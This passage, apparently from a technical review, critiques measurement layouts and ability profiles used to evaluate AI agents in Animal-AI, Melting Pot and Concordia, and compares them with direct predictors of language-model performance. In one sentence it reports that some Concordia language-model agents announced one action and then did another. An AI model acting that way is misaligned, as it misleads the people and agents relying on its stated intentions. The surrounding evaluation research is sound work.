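For object permanence and platforms, the error is more than twice as large when an agent's behaviour depends on something the layout leaves out. For vision, the error is instead larger for the 13 supposedly easier agents, which account for nearly all of the squared error. The reference agents that pass at a fixed rate are a likely source. Agent 2 passes half of the items whatever the size of the reward, so its results contain no information about its visual ability. Its estimated visual ability, 2.9 ± 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, is almost the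 same as the prior.

Burden and colleagues call the errors modest for most abilities but give no baseline. If 27 of 30 agents had an ability of 1 and the other three had 0, guessing 0.9 for every agent would give an error of 0.30. By that standard, the error of 0.38 for ramps is poor.

The layout's predictions for held-out items were better than the plain average for 21 agents, equal for four and worse for five. Across all 30 agents, the mean Brier score was 0.127 for the layout and 0.178 for the average. For agent 6, the scores were 0.067 and 0.250. Someone who knew that agent's rule exactly could expect to score about 0.07, so the layout's predictions for it were already as good as could be expected.

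The five agents on which the layout did worse all passed at least 88% of the items. Agent 1 passed everything, so its average pass rate predicted its results perfectly, while the layout scored 0.022. Burden and colleagues suggest that the layout started from an uninformative prior and had too few items to reach such extreme probabilities. But it had about 1,750 items to learn from, and another possible reason is a ceiling in the printed formulas. Visual ability stops at 6, so for a reward of size 1 the visual term can be at most σ(6 − 4) ≈ 0.88. As in the Olympics layout, this limits the predicted chance that any agent will pass such an item.

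### Where the profiles went wrong

Agent 23 solved the basic and cup tasks and failed the rest. The layout had a tag for platforms but none for the kind of task, and the cup tasks are the only object-permanence tasks without platforms. Team B concluded that the agent had trouble with platforms and perhaps weak object permanence. Burden and colleagues call this a reasonable mistake, since both explanations lead to the same passes and failures.

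The layout predicted agent 23's results almost perfectly, with a Brier score of 0.012 against 0.250 for the average. According to the paper's main text, the agent passes 10% of the other tasks, but in the appendix it fails them all. The appendix is probably right, because chance successes on a tenth of those tasks would have added about 0.05 to any predictor's Brier score, and the layout's was only 0.012.

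The agent's object-permanence estimate was 33 ± 11, about what one would get by knowing only that the ability lies between 14 and the top of the scale. The agent met the demands of the cup tasks, but these are at most 12 because the tasks have only three hiding places. The grid tasks demand more, but the agent's inferred weakness with platforms already explained its failures there, so those tasks could not narrow the estimate.

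Agent 17 had object permanence but a poor memory. Team B found the memory problem but also estimated the agent's object permanence at 28, compared with about 50 for agents without such a flaw. The main text's formula would explain this, because a longer wait raises the demand on both memory and object permanence, so a failure after a long wait could be due to either. Under the appendix's formula, the two abilities would be confused only if items with long waits also tended to have many hiding places.

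The standard deviation of that estimate was only 0.4. Burden and colleagues advise evaluators to suspect a missing ability, or too few items, when the error bars stay wide. But Agent 17 shows that narrow error bars do not guarantee an accurate estimate, because they measure uncertainty on the assumption that the layout is right.

Agents 8 and 14 failed for reasons that had no tag. Agent 8 failed 90% of items with a bright green object in front of the reward, but Team B reported a slight weakness with lava. Agent 14 confused hiding places that looked alike. Such places are most common in the cup and grid tasks, which all have ramps, so Team B reported a slight weakness with ramps. The battery recorded the colours of the objects, but Team B had either overlooked them or not considered them a possible source of bias.

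A layout can also have the right tag but use it in the wrong formula. Agent 12 was biased to the right, the opposite of the agent in the first section. Team B identified this bias, but here too the predictions were hardly better than the average, at 0.218 against 0.235. The printed formula adds the bias to the navigation margin in units of distance. The agent's estimates were 52 for navigation and 6.3 for the bias, so for a reward 20 units away the margin is about 38 on the right and 26 on the left. Both margins give a probability of almost 1, so the side can matter only for rewards about 50 units away. The layout therefore had to treat much of the agent's behaviour as noise, at a level of 0.35.

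### The fraudsters

The two fraudsters are agents 15 and 16. Agent 15, described in the first section, always succeeds where going to the reward's last visible position works and always fails elsewhere. Agent 16 succeeds 95% of the time where this strategy works and 25% of the time where it doesn't. Both received an object-permanence estimate of 50, as high as the perfect agent's.

The battery contained very little evidence against them, because the strategy fails only on some of the 36 chick tasks that need object permanence. Using agent 15's average success rate as the prediction for every item gave a Brier score of 0.007, which implies that the agent failed about 0.7% of the items, or about 15 of the 2,188.

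Even those 15 failures could not lower the estimate much, because an ability low enough to explain them would also predict failure on hundreds of cup and grid items that the agent passed. A chick task offers two sides to search and a grid task offers up to 12 holes, so the chick task has a lower demand in the layout. The best fit is therefore a very high ability, with the few failures attributed to chance.

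Burden and colleagues suggest giving the chick tasks more weight when an agent does well on everything else. This would help only if the analyst already suspects the strategy. The analyst could also tag whether the reward moved after it was last visible, and add an ability to work out where a hidden object has gone. The layout could then represent the difference between the fraudsters and an agent with object permanence, although measuring that difference well would still require more than 15 informative items.

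### What a test battery needs

Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* why the cup and grid tasks need to be combined with the chick tasks. An agent can solve cup and grid tasks by going to where it last saw the reward, but this fails after a blackout. Going behind the largest wall works on many chick tasks, but not when there are three equal walls or holes in the floor. An agent that passes all three kinds of task cannot be relying on either shortcut alone.

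Their results show that relying on one kind of task would be misleading. They built a simple agent that approaches any reward it sees, avoids lava and walks around walls, but has no memory of objects it has seen. It passed about 48% of the chick tasks that were supposed to need object permanence, but only 11% of the cup tasks and 4% of the grid tasks. In the two-team experiment, results on the 36 chick items had to correct any false impression given by results on the 550 cup and grid items. A battery needs enough items on which rival explanations predict different results, however many items it has in total.

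The results for agents 17 and 23 show that an evaluator can confuse the effects of features that do not vary separately. Cup tasks with platforms and grid tasks without them would have shown whether agent 23 had trouble with platforms. For agent 17, the useful items would combine long waits with few hiding places and short waits with many. Testing every combination of features soon requires many items, since four yes-or-no features and three reward positions make 48 combinations even without varying distance, size or time. An evaluator therefore has to decide which confusions are most important to rule out, and will miss any that involve a feature nobody thought to vary.

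Finally, measuring a graded ability requires items both below and above the agent's limit, as with METR's time horizons. Agent 11's eyesight was easy to measure because the rewards ranged from sizes it nearly always missed to sizes it nearly always found. By contrast, an object-permanence estimate of 50 means only that the agent can handle the hardest items in the battery.

### From synthetic agents to real ones

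Experiments with synthetic agents are useful for exposing a layout's faults. If a layout fails to separate two abilities when one simple rule produced all the results, it will probably fail to separate them in a trained agent too. A successful recovery is weaker evidence that the layout will work on trained agents. Team A's passes and failures were independent draws, so they satisfied local independence automatically. Most of the agents also had one simple weakness, defined by features that both teams knew about.

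Trained agents can be much less consistent. Voudouris and colleagues gave 4,202 tasks to ten agents trained with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and Dreamer-v3. One Dreamer agent, which had trained on both the basic tasks and the controls, passed 70% of the grid controls but only 18% of the basic tasks. Agents that moved at random passed 34% of the basic tasks. None of Team A's rules describes an agent like this, and it is hard to say what its true navigation ability would be.

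Researchers can check a layout's predictions for real agents, but not its profiles. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), for example, presents profiles only for language-model agents for which the layout reached an R-squared of at least 0.35 on test data. This threshold excludes profiles that predict badly, but agent 23's profile would have easily met it.

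In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) ran a later recovery test with far more items. They assembled 19,535 benchmark questions tagged with their demands on eight abilities. They drew 20 synthetic agents from the layout's prior, simulated their answers and inferred the abilities from those answers. For each ability, they then correlated the true and estimated values across the agents.

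The layout has a setting for how the margins combine. At 0, the layout averages them, which is fully compensatory, and higher values give the weakest margin more influence. The table shows five of the eight abilities.

| Ability | Items that require it | Correlation, setting 0 | Correlation, setting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information integration and control | 100% | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Language | 100% | 0.67 | 0.90 |
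| Semantic memory (knowledge of facts) | 99% | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Object permanence | 36% | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The abilities that almost every item requires were the hardest to recover under averaging, because the items seldom isolate their effect. Language is an extreme case because every item requires it, and 97% require it at level 1 or 2 on a scale that runs to 5. The battery problem therefore recurs on a test nine times as large.

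Prunty and colleagues chose a setting of 1 because it gave the best result for whichever ability was recovered worst. That choice makes the abilities easier to estimate, but it isn't evidence that real abilities combine in this way. They used the same formulas to simulate the answers and to infer the abilities, so none of their agents could have an unmodelled weakness like agent 8's. As they acknowledge, the test shows that the method can recover abilities if its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are true.

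The test also showed that an agent's average level of ability was hard to estimate when each agent had its own *intercept*, a constant that the layout adds to the combined margin before applying the logistic function. Raising all of an agent's abilities by 1 and lowering its intercept by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged. With separate intercepts, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.92 for the shape of the profile (the agent's relative strengths and weaknesses) but only 0.12 for its average level. With one intercept for all the agents, the correlation for the average level rose to 0.98.

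Burden and colleagues' layouts have no intercept, so they fix the ability level by assuming that an ability equal to the demand always gives a probability of one half on that component. Prunty and colleagues estimate a shared intercept from the data, but this makes the ability levels relative to the other agents in the analysis. Adding or removing an agent can shift all the levels, and layouts were meant to avoid this dependence on a population.

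## What have layouts shown about agents that interact with others?

When a task involves other agents, its demands depend on what those agents do as well as on fixed features such as the distance to a reward. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2014) gives the example of a chase on a grid in which the predators head for one corner while the prey goes to a different cell. One of these predators earns an average reward of −1. If one of its co-players moves at random instead, the predators treat the odd movement as a signal to go to the prey's cell, and the same predator earns almost 1. Its policy and the grid are the same in both cases, so tags that described only the grid would not capture the difference.

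Two studies have fitted measurement layouts to results from contests between agents. *Beyond the high score* covers agents trained by reinforcement learning, and *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* covers agents built on a language model. Both contests used *mixed-motive* games, in which the players' interests partly conflict but everyone can gain from cooperation.

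### The Melting Pot contest

Melting Pot is a suite of two-dimensional games in which several agents share a world. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest in which each scenario combined a *substrate*, the map and its rules, with a *background population* of bots. Teams trained their own agents, the *focal population*, on the substrates but never had access to the bots used in the final test. The four substrates had between 7 and 16 players each. In one of them, Clean Up, a group does well if its members divide their time between cleaning, which is altruistic work, and collecting rewards. One of the bots in Clean Up cleans only when other players do.

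The focal agents outnumber the bots in *resident* scenarios and are outnumbered by them in *visitor* scenarios. The score is the average return per focal agent, rescaled so that the worst baseline agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the final, 23 teams entered up to three populations each, and the organisers ran them on 51 new scenarios. Eight teams beat the best baseline.

This score measures how a group performs. Trivedi and colleagues note that one agent that takes too much of a shared resource may do little harm, while many such agents can be disastrous. The same policy can therefore seem capable in a visitor scenario but not in a resident one. The score also leaves out what happens to the bots. *Cooperative AI Contest*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the later Concordia contest, defines cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social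 welfare. A visitor that lives off the bots' work could get a high Melting Pot score without promoting social welfare.

### From sixteen tags to seven abilities

The organisers tagged every scenario for the presence or absence of 16 features related to cooperation. Time pressure, partner choice and ostracism always occur together, and so do teaching and sanctioning. *Beyond the high score* kept one tag from each group, leaving 13. An ability called "time pressure" in its profiles could therefore equally be skill at choosing partners.

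They then kept only the tags that correlated negatively with the score, because a demand should make a task harder. The seven remaining tags were prosocial newcomers, visitor, time pressure, convention following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

A demand is supposed to be independent of how anyone performs, but this second step used the scores to decide which demands counted. The correlations also pooled all the higher-scoring entries, so a tag that lowers one entry's score and raises another's would have a correlation near zero. Such a tag could easily drop out, even though it would distinguish those two entries better than a tag that lowers everyone's score equally.

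### A layout for continuous scores

A pass or a fail needs only a probability, but a score that can take any value between 0 and 1 needs a distribution over that range. The researchers averaged each entry's scores over blocks of five episodes, rescaled them to run from 0 to 1 and modelled each block with a Beta distribution:

$$\lambda_{ij} = (1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j$$

$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \lambda_{ij}$$

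$$\text{score}_i \sim \text{Beta}\big(\Lambda_i\nu,\ (1-\Lambda_i)\nu\big)$$

Here δ*ᵢⱼ* is 1 if block *i* has demand *j* and 0 if it does not. The ability θ*ⱼ* and the *base chance* ρ both lie between 0 and 1. Each of the seven demands contributes one factor, the ability if the demand is present and the base chance if it is absent. The abilities are non-compensatory because the expected score Λ*ᵢ* is the product of these factors.

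The parameter ν, called the *sample size*, sets how tightly the scores cluster around the expected score. With an expected score of 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.14 if ν is 10 and 0.08 if ν is 30. It is called a sample size because each score can be thought of as the share of successes in ν imaginary trials, but ν is unrelated to the number of episodes. Unlike the noise level in the Animal-AI layouts, ν does not move the prediction towards a constant.

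The researchers describe the base chance, ρ, as an entry's probability of success when no demand is present. In the printed formulas, however, each of the seven absent demands contributes a factor of ρ, so the expected score is ρ to the seventh power. The estimates of ρ run from 0.74 to 0.85, which correspond to expected scores of 0.12 and 0.33. Adding an eighth demand that was never present would multiply every expected score by ρ once more, and a new fit would have to raise ρ to compensate.

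This also changes what the abilities mean. Compared with a scenario that has no demands, adding demand *j* multiplies the expected score by θ*ⱼ*/ρ. Adding the demand therefore leaves the score unchanged if the ability equals the base chance, and raises it if the ability is higher. Burden and colleagues' formula for features that are present or absent avoids this because an absent feature contributes a factor of 1.

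### Did the best entries cooperate?

The researchers found that some abilities were higher in high-scoring entries, but that some low-scoring entries had more reciprocity and convention following. High-scoring entries also had higher base chances, so the researchers concluded that these entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that called for no prosocial ability. The winner had submitted a hard-coded policy tailored to the substrates, and the researchers suggested that leading teams had gained much of their advantage from scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

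The printed formulas support a weaker conclusion. The table compares a Team 1 entry with the lower-scoring Team 10 entry. The first two rows are published estimates, and the others follow from the formulas.

| | Team 1 (entry 3) | Team 10 (entry 23) |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.837 | 0.760 |
| Reciprocity | 0.416 | 0.651 |
| Expected score with no demands | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Expected score with reciprocity only | 0.14 | 0.13 |
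| Share of the score kept | 50% | 86% |

Team 10 has a much higher reciprocity estimate but would not score better where reciprocity is the only demand. It keeps a larger share of its score because its score was lower to begin with. An agent that did equally badly everywhere would keep all of its score, and the layout would estimate its abilities to be as high as its base chance.

The link between high scores and high base chances also results partly from the layout's structure. The researchers describe the tags as sparse, so in most scenarios most of the seven factors equal the base chance. An entry with a high average score will therefore nearly always get a high base chance, whatever the reason for its success.

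A scenario with none of the seven demands can still require cooperation, because the six tags that the researchers discarded for lack of a negative correlation also describe cooperative demands. An entry that was especially good at meeting those demands would get a higher base chance, since the layout does not represent that skill anywhere else. The researchers suggest that discarded tags might represent important abilities if suitably inverted.

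Team 1, one of the leading teams, does stand out in visitor ability. Two of its entries have estimates of 0.97 and 0.98, and no other team's entry exceeds 0.76. Both values are above the entries' base chances, so playing as a visitor raises their expected scores, by 16% for the entry in the table. According to Trivedi and colleagues, visitor scenarios test whether agents can adapt to an unfamiliar culture. These entries may have adapted well, or they may have benefited from the bots' cooperation without contributing. The bots' returns would help distinguish these explanations, but the layout uses only the focal score.

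The contest therefore gives no clear evidence that its best entries were poor cooperators. The hard-coded winner's code is good evidence of specialisation in the four substrates, but the layout adds little to that evidence.

### What the test data could show

The researchers fitted a separate layout to each of the 26 entries. Most entries had 16 block scores for each of the 51 scenarios, or 816 in all. The eight weakest entries had run for 20 episodes per scenario instead of 80, so they had 204 scores each. The researchers used 80% of an entry's scores for fitting and held out the rest. For an entry with 816 scores, they used 653 for fitting and held out 163.

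The researchers compared the layout with the entry's mean score and with three direct predictors trained on the same tags, which were linear regression, XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) and tabPFN (a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from small tables). All of them beat the mean for most entries, and XGBoost and tabPFN did slightly better than the layout and linear regression. None of the methods predicted well for several entries, and the researchers interpreted profiles only where the layout's R-squared exceeded 0.25.

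This test was easy in one respect. The split cannot have kept whole scenarios together, since 653 is not a multiple of 16, and a random split would put scores from nearly every scenario in both the training and test sets. Each scenario's average training score could then have predicted its test scores without any tags. Holding out whole scenarios would have shown whether the tags help predict scores in a new scenario.

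The same repetition violates local independence, so the intervals for the abilities are too narrow. The interval for the Team 1 entry's reciprocity is 0.38 to 0.45, but it is based on 653 scores from at most 51 scenarios.

### Language-model agents in Concordia

In Concordia, agents act by describing their intended actions in ordinary language. A language model called the game master determines what happens, and another model-based component turns the outcome into a score. The 2024 contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. All the agents ran on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and the teams supplied only the scaffolds, so any difference between the agents' abilities comes from the scaffolds.

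The organisers derived the scenarios from five games and varied the time, the place and the number of players. They tagged the games before the contest began, so no agent's results could influence the tagging.

| Game | Situation | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
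| Pub Coordination | Friends choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Negotiation, persuasion |

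The final test used 14 held-out scenarios. As in Melting Pot, the agent under test was in the majority as a resident and in the minority as a visitor. The organisers rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest and 1 the highest theoretically possible in each scenario. The average score was 0.426 overall, nearly 0.9 in one scenario and below 0.5 in most.

The organisers first estimated how each tag affected scores across all the agents. Persuasion, convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour and coordination each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The organisers took this as a sign that the scenarios test cooperation. But the theoretical maximum may be much easier to approach in some games than in others, and a game whose maximum is almost out of reach will make its tags look demanding.

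### What the persuasion estimate measures

To profile the agents, the organisers again fitted a layout with a base chance and a sample size to each one. They kept the tags that correlated negatively with the score, and added indicators for the five games and for the resident or visitor role. They concluded that the top agents differed from the baseline, a simple "rational agent", mainly in persuasion, and that the lowest-scoring agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

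In the table of games, every game except Haggling is tagged with persuasion. If each scenario has the tags of its game, as the organisers' description implies, an agent's persuasion estimate depends on how it did in the other four games compared with Haggling. The data can't show whether top agents were better at persuading others or at some other skill that those four games need and bargaining over fruit doesn't.

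Other tags have the same problem. Coordination, hidden information and social networks occur only in Pub Coordination, and always together. Convention following occurs only in Reality Show. Adding an indicator for each game does not help, because the Reality Show indicator has the same values as the convention following tag. Eight tags and five indicators make 13 features, but five games can supply only five combinations of them. When several features always occur together, the prior determines how the layout divides the credit among them.

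In a maze, an evaluator can move the reward closer without changing anything else. The social equivalent would be two versions of the same game, one where an agent has to change another's mind and one where the other already agrees. Scenarios like these would also test the tagger's judgement. An evaluator can measure a distance of 20 metres, but whether a strike "requires persuasion" depends on how the designer expects the game to go, and an agent may succeed in a different way. For example, if the workers would strike anyway, the agent can get its raise without persuading them.

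Some failures had little to do with cooperation. The language model sometimes failed to produce relevant output, and agents sometimes announced one thing and did another. The layout has no tag for either problem, so if these failures were more common in the longer or more complicated games, they would lower the estimates for those games' tags.

### The comparison with linear regression and XGBoost

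The organisers split the data into training and test sets and compared the layout with two direct predictors, linear regression and XGBoost, which used the same tags, game indicators and role. On both R-squared and root-mean-square error, the layout predicted about as well as linear regression, and XGBoost did better than either. All three generally beat a constant prediction of the agent's mean training score, but for some agents all three did worse. The paper plots the two measures for each agent but does not average them, so it gives no single figure for XGBoost's advantage. It also does not state what share of the data the organisers held out.

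The result modestly supports the layout. Linear regression adds the effects of the features, whereas the layout multiplies abilities. Their accuracy was similar, which gives no reason to prefer the more elaborate layout for prediction. XGBoost was more accurate, so the features contained information that the layout did not use. There were so few combinations of features that XGBoost could have learned much of this information by estimating a separate score for each game and role.

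A layout can also predict better than an agent's own mean without measuring anything particular to that agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every agent scores 0.8 in Haggling and 0.3 in the other games. A layout fitted to any one of them would predict far better than its mean of about 0.4, and would also indicate that the agent had trouble with persuasion, even though all the agents were identical. A harder baseline would be the other agents' average in the same scenario. A layout that beat this baseline would have captured something about the agent beyond how hard each scenario is for everyone.

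The organisers showed an agent's profile only if its test R-squared was at least 0.35, but they did not report how many of the 26 agents, including the baseline, fell short. At that threshold, the layout leaves 65% of the variation in an agent's test scores unexplained. The findings about persuasion and antisocial behaviour therefore cover only agents whose scores followed the tags. An agent that persuaded some partners and failed with others for untagged reasons would probably have been excluded, as would one that did about equally well in every game. The lowest-scoring agents in these findings are the lowest-scoring of those the layout could predict, so their weakness may not be typical of poor agents in general.

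Because the organisers used the test data to choose which profiles to show, some agents near the threshold may also have passed by luck. With only 14 scenarios, a new set could change which agents pass.

### Rankings by Elo and by voting

The contest ranked its agents by Elo, a rating system from chess. If two agents have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the first is expected to beat the second with probability

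$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_1-R_2)/400}}.$$

This is the Rasch model with a rival in place of the item and a different unit. It shares the Rasch model's limitation of giving each agent only one number, so it cannot represent A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

For this reason, the organisers also used voting rules. Copeland's method counts how many rivals an agent beats head to head. Ranked pairs accepts the clearest head-to-head results first and ignores later ones that would contradict them. Iterative maximal lotteries finds the agent, or random mixture of agents, that no rival beats on average. It ranks that agent or mixture first, then repeats the search among the rest.

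After the evaluation phase, the top five agents by Elo and the baseline played with each other in a final. The table gives their ranks, out of 26 in the evaluation phase and out of six in the final. The three voting rules give the same order in the final.

| Agent | Evaluation: Elo | Evaluation: lotteries | Evaluation: Copeland | Evaluation: ranked pairs | Final: Elo | Final: voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
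| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (tie) | 6 | 4 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 (tie) | 4 | 5 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2 (tie) | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| rational_agent | 16 | 15 (tie) | 14 (tie) | 14 | 5 | 6 |

The order at the top reversed when the agents' partners changed, while changing the ranking rule moved agents by a few places. In the evaluation phase, in2ai_megamind beat every other agent head to head under Copeland's method. Its Elo rating was 24 points above taehun_cgcal's, which implies a 53% chance of winning a comparison between them. In the final, taehun_cgcal was 128 points ahead, which implies a 68% chance. This is a large change, but a final with six agents is noisy. The agreement between the ranking rules is weak confirmation because they all use the same results.

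The in2ai_megamind scaffold picks whichever of several "expert" personalities should best counter its opponents. The taehun_cgcal scaffold looks for common ground while considering its own expected profit. The second approach may work better among capable agents that are also trying to understand their partners, but the contest did not test that explanation.

The ability profiles cannot predict the reversal, because the layout has no tag for who the partners are. For the same game and role, it predicts the same score for in2ai_megamind among the organisers' background players as among the other finalists. Predicting the difference would require tags for the partners' behaviour, such as whether they return favours or exploit concessions, and results from the same games with different partners. The profiles do add a breakdown by game and role, which a developer might well find useful, whereas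 Elo ratings closely followed the agents' average scores.

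## Do ability models predict an agent's performance better than direct predictors?

A *direct predictor* is a model trained to forecast scores from features of the item, or of both the item and the subject, without estimating abilities. The linear regression and XGBoost models that matched or beat the layout in the Concordia contest were direct predictors. In a much larger comparison, on thousands of questions, direct predictors did better than a formula based on estimated abilities. But ability models can do some things that most direct predictors can't, such as forecasting how a language model will perform in a scaffold that nobody has tried it with.

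### What each method needs and what it can predict

The simplest alternative to an ability model is the subject's average score. It needs no extra work, but it predicts the same chance of success on every item, so it can at most help an evaluator choose between subjects. Even that choice can be wrong when the tasks change. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) describes a competition with 149 teams whose agents worked on industrial maintenance. It compares the public ranking with the ranking on hidden tasks using rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.69 for 20 teams on the planning track and −0.13 for 13 teams on the execution track. With so few teams, the second figure has an interval from −0.64 to 0.45, so the execution rankings may still have been moderately related.

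An *assessor* is a direct predictor that forecasts one subject's result on each item. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues introduced the term in 2022. An assessor's input can be the item's demand tags, an embedding of its text or the text itself. Assessors can help avoid wasted runs. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a small language model learned to predict a larger one's failures from the questions alone, and filtered out nearly half of those failures before the larger model ran.

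| Method | Data it needs | Can it predict a new item? | Can it predict a new subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | The subject's past results | Only with the same number for every item | No |
| Regression or tree ensemble on demand tags | Tags and the subject's results | Yes, once someone has tagged it | No |
| Predictor on embeddings, or fine-tuned language model | Item texts and the subject's results | Yes | No |
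| Rasch model and its relatives | Results of many subjects on shared items | No | After it has attempted some of the items |
| Item response model with item features | The same, plus features of the items | Yes | After it has attempted some of the items |
| Measurement layout | Tags, linking functions and the subject's results | Yes, once someone has tagged it | No |

To predict how a subject with no results will perform, a model also needs features of the subject, such as which language model it runs on or how that language model scores on other tests.

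### Demand tags against the text of the question

Zhou and colleagues built assessors for 15 language models from the models' answers to 16,108 questions in 20 benchmarks. A language model used rubrics to grade each question on 18 demands, from 0 to "5 or above". A nineteenth score, *unguessability*, ranges from 0 for a question that reveals its answer to 100 for one that is fully open-ended.

The researchers compared three assessors. The first was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. Its inputs were the 19 tags. The second was also a random forest, but its input was the average of the GloVe embeddings of the question's words. GloVe is an older technique that represents each word by a fixed list of numbers. The third was LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) to predict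 from a question's text whether the subject would answer it correctly.

They tested the assessors on random held-out questions, on held-out tasks from the 63 in the data, and on held-out benchmarks. Each table cell gives the AUROC (higher is better), followed by the calibration error (lower is better). The averages give more weight to the more accurate subjects.

| Held out | Forest on tags | Forest on embeddings | Fine-tuned LLaMA |
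|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 |
| New tasks | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.788 / 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.480 / 0.114 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

On random questions, the fine-tuned model ranks items as well as the forest trained on tags. The forest is clearly better on new benchmarks, and its probabilities are much better calibrated in both cases. It also trains faster, taking 4 seconds per subject compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. The 4 seconds don't include the tagging, which required nearly 290,000 grades.

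Two of the three assessors use the same algorithm, a random forest, but the one trained on embeddings predicted much worse on new benchmarks and the one trained on tags did not, so the difference must come from their inputs. A word associated with failure in one benchmark may be unrelated to failure in another, whereas a high demand for logical reasoning probably makes a question harder in both.

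The embeddings' AUROC of 0.480 is worse than guessing, and for some subjects it fell below 0.4. The way of testing may partly explain these low scores. Suppose there are only two benchmarks, equal in size, and a subject passes 80% of one and 40% of the other. A predictor that learns only the average of its training data would predict 0.4 for the easy benchmark after training on the hard one, and 0.8 for the hard benchmark after training on the easy one. Pooling both sets of predictions gives an AUROC of 0.29. With 20 benchmarks the effect is much smaller, but an uninformative predictor could still score below 0.5.

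The forest on tags also predicted less well on new benchmarks, mainly for models that reason step by step before answering. Its AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.710 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for the general decline. The benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands, so a new benchmark often contains unfamiliar combinations, and the data include few questions that are too hard for the best models.

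A few of the 19 tags account for most of the predictive power. Zhou and colleagues trained a forest on only unguessability, atypicality (how unusual the question is) and volume (how much work it involves), none of which describes a kind of knowledge or reasoning. It reached an AUROC of 0.742 on random questions and 0.644 on new benchmarks. Another forest, trained on the six most informative tags, reached 0.811 on random questions and 0.742 on new benchmarks, where it did almost as well as a forest trained on all 19. An evaluator can therefore predict many of a model's results without knowing much about its abilities.

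### Do estimated abilities add anything to the tags?

None of these three assessors estimates an ability, so the results show that demand tags are useful for prediction but not that abilities are. One way to see what abilities could add is to compare a layout with logistic regression on the same tags. For a single subject, logistic regression predicts

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\Big(c - \sum_k w_k d_k\Big),$$

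where *dₖ* is the item's demand of kind *k*, *wₖ* is the weight of that demand and *c* is a constant. A compensatory layout that adds up the weighted margins predicts

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k(\theta_k - d_k)\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\theta_k - \sum_k w_k d_k\Big).$$

The abilities θ*ₖ* enter only through their weighted sum, which is a single number equivalent to *c*. The two models therefore make identical predictions, and the evaluator cannot tell from the subject's results how much each ability contributes to the sum. Estimated abilities can improve on the regression only if they combine in some other way, such as a product, or if the evaluator uses information beyond the subject's own results, such as a prior.

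Logistic regression on the 19 tags did fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.801 on random questions, 0.781 on new tasks and 0.710 on new benchmarks. These scores are 0.03 to 0.04 below the random forest's. On new benchmarks, most of the gap comes from the six subjects that reason step by step. For example, the regression scored 0.607 for o1 and the forest scored 0.710. For the other nine subjects, the two methods were within 0.02 of each other, and the regression was better calibrated for eight of them. Zhou and colleagues attribute the forest's advantage to effects that a linear model cannot represent, such as one demand mattering more when another is high. It is unclear why these effects should matter more for reasoning models.

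The researchers also tested a formula that predicts results from the ability profile, which they call an *algebraic assessor*. For each of the 18 demands, it converts the margin between the subject's ability *aᵢ* and the item's demand *dᵢ* into a probability. It adds a term for how guessable the question is and takes a generalised mean of all 19 numbers:

$$S = \left[\frac{1}{19}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{18}\sigma(a_i-d_i)^r + \Big(\frac{100-UG}{100}\Big)^r\right)\right]^{1/r}.$$

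*UG* is the unguessability, and the exponent *r* sets how much the weakest terms count. At *r* = 1 the formula is the ordinary average, and as *r* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the nineteenth root of the product.

| *r* | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.738 | 0.206 |
| 0.25 | 0.757 | 0.106 |
| 1 | 0.741 | 0.137 |

Even with the best value of *r*, the formula does worse than logistic regression on random questions. The comparison probably favours the formula, because Zhou and colleagues report no held-out split for it and identified the best *r* from these same results.

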